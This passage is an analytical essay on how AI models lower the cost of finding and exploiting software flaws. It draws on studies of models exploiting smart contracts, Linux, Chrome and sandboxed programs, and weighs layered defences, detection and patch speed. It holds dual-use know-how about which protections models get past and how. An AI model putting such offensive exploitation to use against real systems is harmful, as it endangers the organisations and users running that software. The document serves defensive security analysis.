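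The smallest products become worth attacking only if the total cost of an attack falls, and the $20 covers only the search. If someone still has to spend $1,000 worth of time writing the exploit and working out how to make money from it, attacking a product with 2,000 users loses money even if the search is free.

A higher profit per victim has the same effect as a cheaper exploit. Carlini and colleagues used language models to search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The models found twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. One model also identified an employee who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. If this kind of search raised the average profit from 25 cents to $2.50 per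 user, each of the smallest products in the table would bring in $5,000, and even a $1,000 exploit would be profitable.

To test the search itself, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, read the code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw. The researchers thought this was still too expensive for an attacker, but the cost of checking the reports was probably a bigger obstacle. The three extensions with high-severity flaws had fewer than 3,000 users in total, so an attacker would have needed to make about 9 cents per user to recover the $270. Checking all 54 reports by hand, at an hour each and $150 an hour, would have added $8,100, or $2.70 per user. Newer models can do much of that checking.

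Only one of the developers replied to the researchers and fixed the extension. An attacker who finds a flaw in neglected software may therefore be able to exploit it for a long time.

### Better uses for an expert's time

The formula leaves out what else the attacker could do with the same time. In the table, 110 products are worth attacking at $30,000 per exploit. An expert who can write ten exploits a year will choose the ten largest products. Each of the other hundred would yield a profit of $20,000, and they are safe only because the expert can earn more from the larger ones.

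This is the commercial obscurity that Adam Chlipala described. In Sistany's summary, the shortage of expert hours protected software outside the largest products, and automated discovery removes that protection. An attacker using a model can search the ten largest products and the next hundred at the same time.

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by someone who found and exploited vulnerabilities professionally for 15 years, describes how experts used to choose their targets. Exploit developers would study even the tedious details of how programs draw fonts, because it helped them break into browsers. Few made a similar effort with the routers, printers and other devices found in every regional bank and hospital chain. Ransomware attacks on such places could be lucrative, but the most skilled people could earn more from a reliable Chrome exploit. The essay predicts that attackers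 will now aim at everything. It treats devices that somebody has to visit in person to patch as a bigger concern than Chrome and the main phone operating systems, which have expert staff and update themselves.

Computation is also limited, so an attacker with a small budget still has to choose among targets. But a gang can buy more computation with the profits from its last attack, whereas training another expert takes years. The people who negotiate ransoms and launder money are harder to replace, and their time may become the new limit on how many small targets a gang can attack.

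Chlipala also points out that developers can use the same cheap search to check their code before shipping it. Sistany agrees, but thinks this leaves out most of the problem. Much of the world runs on old software that either has no new release in preparation or is maintained by teams without security training. Attackers can start searching it now, while replacing it will take about a decade.

New software adds to the supply of easy targets. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says that when people without security knowledge ask AI to write programs for them, the results are generally full of vulnerabilities. Many of these programs probably have only a handful of users, so even at $20 per flaw an attacker would need a good reason to look at one, perhaps access to a customer database.

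### Programs that hold money

Smart contracts, the programs that control cryptocurrency, provide the best test of these ideas in monetary terms. Anyone can read a contract's code and its balance on the blockchain, so attackers know before they start how much they could steal. A successful exploit transfers the money directly, without a ransom to negotiate or stolen files to sort through. Researchers can run the exploit on a simulated copy of the blockchain and measure how much money it steals. With ordinary software, they would have to guess how many people an attack would affect and how much each would lose.

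Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a research project with Anthropic, assembled 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight tries each per contract, exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of that success may come from training data that included public descriptions of the attacks. On contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million.

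Two of the 19 contracts account for 92 per cent of that money. The other 17 share about $370,000, or less than $22,000 each on average. Xiao and colleagues also report that the models' total takings doubled every 1.3 months over the year, but this trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited the two most lucrative contracts.

The value of an exploit depended mostly on how much money the contract held, and had no meaningful relationship with the complexity of the contract's code. This supports treating the potential gain and the cost of an attack as separate terms. The number of victims also mattered. In one of the two largest cases, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness.

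These results can't show whether an attack would be profitable, because the contracts were already known to be vulnerable. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws to test profitability. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts, partly by requiring at least $1,000 available for trading. Each model found two zero-days.

| | Whole search | Per contract examined | Per exploit |
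|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Cost of GPT-5 | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

The profit is small and uncertain. Two finds in 2,849 contracts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 400 and one in 12,000, so an attacker repeating the search elsewhere could earn several times the outlay or lose most of it. Profit also depends on timing. The more valuable exploit was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

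Other people also found both flaws. Four days after the model found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners. Only the first person to exploit such a flaw gets the money, so if many attackers examined the same contracts, each would pay for a whole search but collect only part of the money, and the profit could disappear.

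If searching cost less, attackers could profit from contracts that hold less money. At the rate in this test, an attacker spends $1,738 for each vulnerable contract found and breaks even only if the average exploit yields that much. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70 per cent. If the whole search cost fell by the same proportion, the break-even yield would be about $520.

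Losses from real cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 are consistent with a move towards smaller targets. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites counts by PeckShield, which tracks cryptocurrency thefts: 16 hacks in January, 15 in February, 20 in March, around 40 a month from April to June and a record 50 in August. But August's losses totalled $136 million, about half of July's, and averaged $2.7 million per hack. The data company CoinGecko counted 245 incidents and $3.63 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026, an average of nearly $15 million. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two companies may not count the same incidents and a single enormous theft can distort an average, but the rise in the number of attacks is clearer.

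zkSecurity attributes the change to AI. It says that advanced cryptographic software used to have a kind of accidental shelter, because the code was hard to understand and simpler contracts often held more money. In June 2026, attackers drained Aztec Connect, a retired service built on such cryptography, twice within a few days, taking about $2.2 million each time. The explanation is plausible, but zkSecurity sells audits and AI tools for this kind of software, and a count of hacks can't show how the attackers found the flaws.

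Xiao and colleagues regard their dollar figures as a lower bound on the economic impact of the models' wider hacking abilities. That seems fair for total harm, but their profit per flaw is probably a poor guide to what attackers would earn from flaws in ordinary software, where they have to do much more work between finding a flaw and getting paid.

### Cheaper ways in

An attacker can break into a company without a new flaw. Pesoli and colleagues list known vulnerabilities, stolen passwords, deception, insiders and access through suppliers among the alternatives, any of which can cost less than developing an exploit.

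Whether an exploit is cheaper than stolen passwords depends on the number of victims. Suppose a gang can buy a working password for a typical company for $500, or spend $30,000 on an exploit that works against every company using a certain product. If both give equally useful access, the exploit is cheaper only when the gang uses it on more than 60 companies. If the exploit costs $1,000, it is cheaper for three or more. So cheap discovery should lead some attackers to switch from passwords to exploits even when they attack the same companies as before.

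Those switches wouldn't add victims. A gang that can already get in with a $500 password saves at most $500 per company by switching to an exploit, even a free one. The new danger is to companies where the cheap routes fail, perhaps because their staff need a physical key as well as a password to log in. Attackers can also use N-days instead of zero-days, and models have made N-days cheaper too, as Quantro Security's $2.83 demonstrations suggest.

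Verizon's annual study of data breaches may show the switch happening. In the 2026 edition, 31 per cent of breaches began with exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, while the share that began with abuse of passwords and other credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Exploitation was the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon suggested that attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

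AI is unlikely to explain most of that change. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before the models that made discovery cheap in 2026. Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in Verizon's method. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon moved pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to deceive someone, into its own category. Attackers also still use passwords after breaking in. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39 per cent of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage.

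Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw no such jump. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, but their share was 32 per cent in 2025, down from 33 per cent the year before. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones someone and talks them into giving access, rose to second place with 11 per cent. Email phishing fell from 14 to 6 per cent. Mandiant also wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. If cheaper exploits had driven the increase Verizon reported, Mandiant's investigators should probably have seen some increase too.

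An attacker's best route also depends on the target. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6 per cent of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated, compared with 23 per cent for voice phishing and 16 per cent for stolen credentials. One likely reason is that cloud providers patch much of the software themselves, so the customer's staff and their logins are the easier way in. Cheap discovery would have to make exploits much more common before they became the main threat to these customers.

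Few of the exploits in these studies are likely to have been zero-days. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues, while software makers and researchers published tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that year. The count leaves out any zero-day that nobody detected. Almost half of the 90 were in business technology, where one flaw can give attackers access to many companies at once.

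### Which flaws attackers used in 2026

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck data that Clubic reported that month. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

When the total grows, a constant share means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, while the 2025 total would include fewer than 700. It is also a little surprising that the share didn't fall, as it would have if defenders had simply been recording thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker wanted. The 2026 share could still rise, because attackers may yet use some of the newest flaws.

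*Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) looks at a much more dangerous group, the flaws that let a stranger into an internet-facing business system without a password or any action by a user. Researchers and software makers published about 126 of these per quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. Attackers exploited about 12 per quarter in 2025. They had exploited 30 of the 617 by early November, and Saxe expects that number to reach about 39 as more attacks come to light. On that estimate, the share exploited fell from about 10 to 6 per cent, but the number exploited more than tripled. Saxe thinks attackers benefited from the increase but couldn't fully work the extra flaws into their operations.

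Saxe also compared different kinds of makers, which is close to a direct test of the prediction about small products. The figures cover remotely exploitable flaws published in 2026 and exclude device makers.

| Maker | Flaws published | Exploited on a mass scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-market and smaller vendors | 2,002 | 19 | 0.95% |
| Large vendors | 3,546 | 6 | 0.17% |
| Microsoft | 1,323 | 2 | 0.15% |
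| Open-source projects | 5,416 | 6 | 0.11% |
| Plug-ins and small projects | 5,888 | 4 | 0.07% |
| Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon | 2,319 | 0 | 0% |

Attackers most heavily exploited flaws in products that connect company networks to the internet, made by mid-sized and smaller vendors such as Ivanti and Citrix. These products have far fewer users than a phone, but each customer is a business that might pay a large ransom. In Carlini and colleagues' formula, a high profit per victim makes up for the small number of victims. Saxe mainly blames the vendors' small security budgets and customers sometimes having to install patches themselves. Both explanations could be right, since a product with rich customers and slow patching is an especially good target.

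The smallest projects had the lowest share of any group except the four technology giants. This is only weak evidence against the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that attackers will move to products with few users, because a plug-in with 500 users can't suffer mass exploitation in the usual sense, and its users are unlikely to hire an investigator who would report an attack. The figures also cover a single year, so they can't show whether attackers have moved towards smaller vendors or always preferred them. Saxe warns that the underlying data are partial and noisy, and the device makers he left out include those whose routers and printers *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes as most exposed.

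Server logs can show interest in small targets that never appears in breach statistics. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, which has a fairly small community. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, his own web server began receiving requests that matched the flaw. Automated scanners constantly try flaws of this type on every server they can reach, so the timing may be a coincidence. If it wasn't, somebody was watching for changes to a library that few expert attackers would once have bothered to read.

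## How do layers of defence raise the cost of an attack?

A single flaw in a small web library may be enough for an attacker to take over the server that runs it. In a phone, a browser or a well-maintained server, a similar flaw usually gets the attacker only as far as the next defence. Engineers call this layering, or defence in depth. Many of the layers are mitigations, which leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit.

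A layer of defence adds more to the cost of an attack when the attacker has to get past every layer in a single try. As an invented example, suppose an AI agent gets past one layer in 1 of 10 tries, another in 1 of 20 and a third in 1 of 50, and each try costs $20. If the agent has to pass all three in one try and start again after any failure, it succeeds on average once in 10 × 20 × 50, or 10,000, tries, which cost $200,000. If it can solve each layer separately and keep the result, it needs an average of only 10 + 20 + 50, or 80, tries, which cost $1,600.

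| | All layers in one attempt | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $200,000 | $1,600 |
| Original model, with a fourth layer passed in 1 of 10 tries | $2,000,000 | $1,800 |
| Model ten times as likely to pass each of the three layers | $200 | $160 |

Layers therefore multiply the cost of an attack only when the attacker can't solve them one by one. This multiplied cost also falls fastest as models improve. If a model becomes ten times as likely to pass each of three layers, the cost of passing them all in a single attempt falls a thousandfold, while the cost of solving them separately falls only tenfold. The fourth layer, which added $1.8 million against the original model, would add nothing to the better model's $200 cost, because that model would pass it every time.

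An attacker who has a copy of the software can usually work on one layer at a time, because nobody is watching and a failed attempt uses up only tokens. In the break-even condition, N × (p × G − c − r) > F, defeating a layer this way adds to F, which the attacker pays once and spreads over all N targets. A layer that the attacker has to get past again at every target lowers p, the chance of success at that target, and may also raise r, the expected cost of being caught.

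In practice, some layers don't cover the flaw, although the example assumes that all of them do. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues report that none of the mitigations that would normally obstruct such an exploit applied to that code. They might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code alone. So a list of a system's defences can overstate its protection.

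### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between friction, which makes an attack tedious but not impossible, and hard barriers, which an attacker can pass only by finding another flaw or a missing secret. They expect friction to become considerably weaker against attackers who use models, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. A defence that adds forty hours of work costs an attacker $6,000 if an expert does it at $150 an hour, but perhaps only a few dollars in tokens if a model does it.

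One example of a hard barrier is a Linux defence that places the kernel at a random location in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who can change the kernel's memory then doesn't know which part to change. Better reasoning doesn't help to guess a random number. If a secret has a billion equally likely values, any model needs about half a billion guesses on average to find it.

But the attacker can look for another flaw that reveals the secret, as Mythos Preview did on Linux. Carlini and colleagues also found a case in which the kernel deliberately disclosed one of its memory locations to ordinary programs. So a hard barrier adds about the cost of finding one more flaw, and that cost has been falling. The distinction between hard barriers and friction still matters, because each extra flaw an attack needs is another that a patch can remove. But it is a matter of degree, and a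 barrier that was hard in 2025 may be mostly friction for an attacker who can find the extra flaw for a few hundred dollars.

### The Linux kernel from April to October

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a number of memory flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. Even after several thousand scans, the model had not turned any of these flaws into a working remote exploit, which the researchers attributed to the kernel's layered defences.

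Mythos Preview did defeat the same kernel when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it gained complete control by chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws. A single flaw often allowed only one forbidden action, such as reading the kernel's memory, and wasn't much use alone. One likely reason an account helps is that its holder can run programs on the machine and see what happens, which makes it easier to defeat one layer at a time.

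The model could also exploit published flaws. Anthropic's team gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to use them to gain full control succeeded. One of these exploits, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The defence against remote attack lasted about six more months. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five laboratory attacks built by an unreleased model. One of them takes complete control of a Linux server over the network. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each attack achieved and required.

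| Target | What the attack achieved | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Complete control over the network, without a login | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections |
| Chrome | Running code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | A visit to a malicious page |
| Safari | Reading data from other sites the user was signed in to | A visit to a malicious page |
| Android | Copying photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical possession of the phone |
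| Windows | Crashing a server and keeping it down | A server that answers requests in HTTP/3, a newer web protocol |

Anthropic had reported every flaw to the software's makers beforehand. It says the work needed little human involvement, but The Hacker News notes that Anthropic doesn't break down what people did at each step. If experts did much of the planning, the result is weaker evidence of what a gang could do with the same model.

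The Linux attack works only on servers that accept multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths at once. This requirement protects many machines, but a server can accept multipath TCP without its administrator intending it. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), programs that wait for connections and are written in the language Go have requested the feature by default since Go version 1.24. The kernel's security team rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE gave it scores between 5.9 and 8.1.

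In April, the kernel's layers stopped a model that could already exploit flaws in every major browser. That protection lasted only until the next improvement in models, as one would expect from the invented example.

### The same flaws with the defences switched on

A better way to measure a mitigation is to test the same model on the same flaws with and without it. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) did this with the 898 patched flaws on which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were compared earlier. They first tested the models with several standard defences off, then switched the defences on and re-ran the tasks the models had solved.

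| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Share that survived | Cost per exploit, off | Cost per exploit, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% | About $260 | About $1,480 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% | About $420 | About $7,600 |
| Four weaker models together | 38 | 0 | 0% | | |

The costs are estimates based on Wang and colleagues' average cost per task. The estimates assume that an attacker tries to exploit all 898 flaws, that a task costs the same with the defences on or off, and that a model can't exploit a flaw with the defences on if it couldn't with them off.

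On these estimates, the defences made each exploit nearly six times as expensive for GPT-5.5 and eighteen times as expensive for GPT-5.4. They also widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview produced about three times as many exploits as GPT-5.4 without the defences and fifteen times as many with them. GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times against the defences, which is too few for a precise ratio, but even if it would typically succeed eight or nine times, the gap would be about fivefold. The wider gap matches the invented example's result for protection that multiplies, where a small improvement at each step matters much more when there are more steps.

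The test probably exaggerates the effect of the defences. Some of the original successes involved luck and would have failed on a second attempt even with the defences off. However, the full defences of a real browser or server should stop more attacks than the few that Wang and colleagues switched on.

*CyberBinGym* (2026) has a smaller comparison that separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex exploited 20 flaws in programs without the usual protections. When the same programs had five standard protections, Codex still identified 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. The protections seem to have left discovery mostly intact and made exploitation much harder. *CyberBinGym* cautions that part of the drop came from variation between runs and from faults in delivering the test services, so the protections don't account for all 18 failures.

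An experiment from January 2026 used more layers of defence on a smaller target. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. He set six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits.

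Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run of that length cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. This budget was enough for every scenario except the hardest, and most solutions took less than an hour. The hardest scenario combined six protections, including a sandbox and a hardware check, and Heelan had also removed the program's own functions for using files. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel.

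If each of the six protections had multiplied the cost by ten, even an exploit that would otherwise cost $1 would have cost $1 million. The actual cost was much lower, probably because the agents had a private copy of the program and an automatic way to check their work, so they could defeat the protections a piece at a time. Heelan concludes that attackers should soon be limited by how many tokens they can use rather than how many hackers they employ.

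He notes that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so the result suggests that models will manage the larger engines but doesn't prove it. He also notes that the exploits used known gaps in the protections, the same ones human experts use, and didn't defeat any protection in a new and general way. This leaves defenders some hope, because closing one of those gaps would stop every exploit that relies on it.

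### Removing a whole class of flaw

Other defences stop a kind of flaw from existing. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java, for example, rule out memory errors in ordinary code, so someone searching that code for them will find none, even with a larger budget or a better model.

The main gap is that these languages let programmers switch the protection off for selected passages of code, which they have to do when the code deals directly with hardware. Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such passage in a virtual machine monitor, a program cloud companies use to separate customers who share a computer. A malicious customer could easily have used the error to crash the computer, but the model didn't manage to build a working exploit that did more.

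The flaw shows that defenders should look for memory errors in the unprotected passages, although one flaw in one product is too little evidence to tell how many such errors the language prevented. If 2 per cent of a million-line program is unprotected, the search can concentrate on 20,000 lines. This is close to Anderson's old suggestion of making the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely.

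Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic flaws, such as those Mythos Preview found in several web applications, which let a stranger become an administrator without logging in. Most operating systems and browsers still consist largely of older, memory-unsafe code. Carlini and colleagues suggest using models to speed up the move to safer systems, which would make it cheaper to remove whole classes of flaws.

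Hardware can check memory accesses in existing code without anyone rewriting it. In one approach, the processor gives each block of memory a tag and stops the program when it uses a pointer with the wrong tag. Suppose there are sixteen possible tags and an exploit needs three stray accesses, each with a random chance of matching. All three must match in the same attempt, so the exploit works on average once in 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, attempts. Almost every failure crashes the program, which gives the defender a chance to notice. This is a hard barrier unless another flaw reveals the tags, which would remove the guesswork.

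An attacker can also avoid a hardware check by targeting something it doesn't cover. Heelan's hardest scenario included a check that guards a program's record of where to return after each function, and GPT-5.2 reached its goal without breaking it. Similarly, both of the exploits that survived in *CyberBinGym* used memory that the protections didn't guard.

Formal proof goes further than either of these. Engineers specify what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code does it for every input. Chlipala favours this approach because a proof permanently rules out a whole category of bugs, whereas a scan finds them one at a time. Sistany agrees, and thinks the falling cost of proofs matters more than the falling cost of scans. A company must repeatedly decide, usually under a deadline, which of its known flaws to fix, but it only has to decide once to adopt a rule that excludes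 a category of flaw.

Cryptographic software seems a good place to start, because its standards specify precisely what the code should do. For example, Mythos Preview found weaknesses in some of the most popular cryptography libraries, all caused by mistakes in implementing the algorithms. These weaknesses let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications.

A proof shows only that a system follows its specification, though, and the specification may be wrong. If the payroll system's specification lets any manager see any salary, the software can pass the proof and still leak salaries. Sistany thinks this is a serious limit, because design mistakes about who may trust whom are often the flaws that companies leave unfixed and attackers value most. Proof may therefore remove most flaws but leave much of their total value to attackers. When a proof fails just before a release, a company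 may also be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, so he wants changes to a specification to get the same security review as changes to code. He bases his case for proof on how organisations make decisions, not on a count of the flaws it has prevented.

### Making failure expensive

An attacker can develop an exploit in private, but has to use it on a real system where somebody may be watching. Heelan distinguishes tasks that an agent can solve offline from those in which a wrong move can end the whole search. The second kind includes moving through a company's network, keeping access to it and copying out its data. He thinks his experiment is much weaker evidence about these tasks, because an attacker can't just use more tokens to make more attempts.

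Suppose each try works with probability p and the defender catches a failed try with probability q, which ends the attack. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q).

| Chance that a try works | No failures caught | One failure in five caught | Every failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Certain eventually | 5% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | Certain eventually | 36% | 10% |
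| 1 in 2 | Certain eventually | 83% | 50% |

Without detection, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by paying for more tries. Detection can end the attack before those tries are used. If a defender detects one failed try in five, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before it is caught, whatever its budget. Detection is less effective against a more reliable attacker. If half of all tries work, the same defender stops only one attack in six.

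Models are getting better at writing reliable exploits. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers value reliability. For one published flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. An expert said they had discussed the same plan with the creator of another exploit and dismissed it as too complex. A defender who relies on crashes to detect attacks would probably see fewer of them if the attacker used such a reliable exploit.

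Tests of AI agents provide little evidence about the effect of defenders who watch for intruders. AISI's simulated attack, for example, did not penalise Mythos Preview for conspicuous activity. Repeating the test with an alarm that ended the attempt would directly measure how much detection helps. In the meantime, Heelan suggests watching whether companies succeed in selling agents that run production computer systems without people. If they do, the same models can probably act carefully enough inside somebody else's network.

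Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. The cheap Firefox exploits would have needed a further exploit to get out of the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview, the best model of the spring, got past a smaller sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine in more than half of the ExploitBench test cases. In *ExploitGym*, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits for that engine still worked when Wang and colleagues switched on the same sandbox and randomised memory locations. Together, these defences roughly doubled the model's cost per exploit, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. In the same test, they stopped all 15 of GPT-5.4's exploits.

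A sandbox is also software and has its own flaws. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic had found 62 serious flaws in Chrome that Google fixed by October, 13 of which allowed a sandbox escape. The laboratory attack on Chrome had to exploit four flaws in sequence. Without isolation, it would presumably have needed fewer, and Google would have had fewer chances to stop it by patching one of them.

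Limiting privileges means giving each user and program only the powers they need. It is often the layer that takes the least effort, because it can be as simple as switching off a feature. The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) describes four exploits that give an ordinary user complete control. Three of them need a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create private environments in which they have some of an administrator's powers. Switching the feature off stops those three but not the fourth, and may break some legitimate software. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues published in detail also required a permission that users lack on most hardened machines, but Carlini and colleagues were reporting several others of similar complexity that needed no special permission.

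### Certificates that price an attacker's time

The Common Criteria certification scheme scores an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. A product can pass with known flaws if attacks on them score high enough. Companies advertise the best result, which means that exploiting the remaining flaws is judged to require an attacker with "beyond-high" potential.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product passes certification if every known attack on it scores at least 20 points. One attack scores exactly 20, with 8 points for taking three months, 7 for needing an expert and 5 for needing special equipment. If a model later lets a beginner do the same work in a day, time and expertise may score nothing, which would cut the total to 5. The product would then fail if it were retested, although neither it nor the flaw has changed. Until then, its certificate would still list the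 flaw as out of reach.

Sistany argues that cheap models make old scores out of date in this way because they most directly reduce the time and expertise an attack requires. He wants evaluators to record the price they assume for an attacker's hours and regularly check whether it still holds. The argument is strongest for software that an attacker can study in private. It is weaker for a bank card whose chip a thief can read only with laboratory equipment, because models don't make that equipment cheaper. A score that depends mainly on equipment may stay accurate for years, but one that depends on three months of an expert's time could already be wrong.

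## Can defenders find and fix flaws fast enough to make the search unprofitable?

An attacker can make money from an exploit only until the flaw is fixed on the victim's machine, so defenders can make an attack unprofitable by fixing flaws quickly as well as by making exploits expensive to develop. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to develop and brings in $1,000 for each day it works. The attacker breaks even after twenty days, but loses $10,000 if a patch reaches every victim on day ten. If the exploit costs only $1,280, the cost per flaw in OpenAI's Linux search, the attacker profits on the second day.

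The defender's delay has three parts. Someone on the defending side has to find the flaw, the maker has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. The low rediscovery rates suggest that finding the flaw can take years, and the maintainers' backlog lengthens the wait for a patch. Users can start installing the patch once it is released, but the release also helps attackers.

### What a patch gives away

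A patch shows where the flaw was. Anyone can read the change in open-source software, and an attacker can find it in closed software by comparing the program before and after the update. *CyberBinGym* notes that this comparison used to take considerable expertise and often days or weeks of analysis. Carlini and colleagues wrote that once a flaw is published, only the time it takes to turn the patch into an exploit delays mass attacks.

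Carlini and colleagues measured that time for two old Linux flaws. In each case, Mythos Preview started with the flaw's catalogue number and the identifier of the change that fixed it, and worked without human help. The first exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. The second, mentioned earlier, combined two flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers chose these two to show what the model could do, so they may not be typical. Both exploits give control only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Quantro Security's demonstrations of published flaws cost far less, a median of $2.83, but also did less.

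Criminals have started to work at this speed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

### How quickly organisations install patches

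The best data on patching cover the flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which are the ones an organisation has most reason to fix. Verizon examined more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report. The figures below come from CyberScoop's and Sistany's accounts of that report and from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied much of the data. A case is one flaw on one machine.

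| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Cases still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Total cases | 296 million | 527 million |

By these figures, organisations closed about 343 million cases within 28 days in 2025, almost 60 per cent more than the 216 million they closed that quickly the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78 per cent, so those still open after 28 days more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. About 9 per cent of cases stayed open much longer.

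Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, compared with Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere, while Abbasi's figure measures individual cases and includes only closed ones.

Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools can't close the gap, and that organisations need to automate repairs. Qualys sells products for this purpose. Four years of data on teams that need human approval for each change suggest a limit to what such teams can do, but can't show how much automation would help. The data also predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, as Help Net Security points out, so organisations were falling behind before it began.

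Some attacks begin too early for quick patching to prevent them. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers exploit in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29 per cent of them on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, up from 24 per cent in 2024. Not all of these were zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some makers had published a warning before the catalogue entry appeared.

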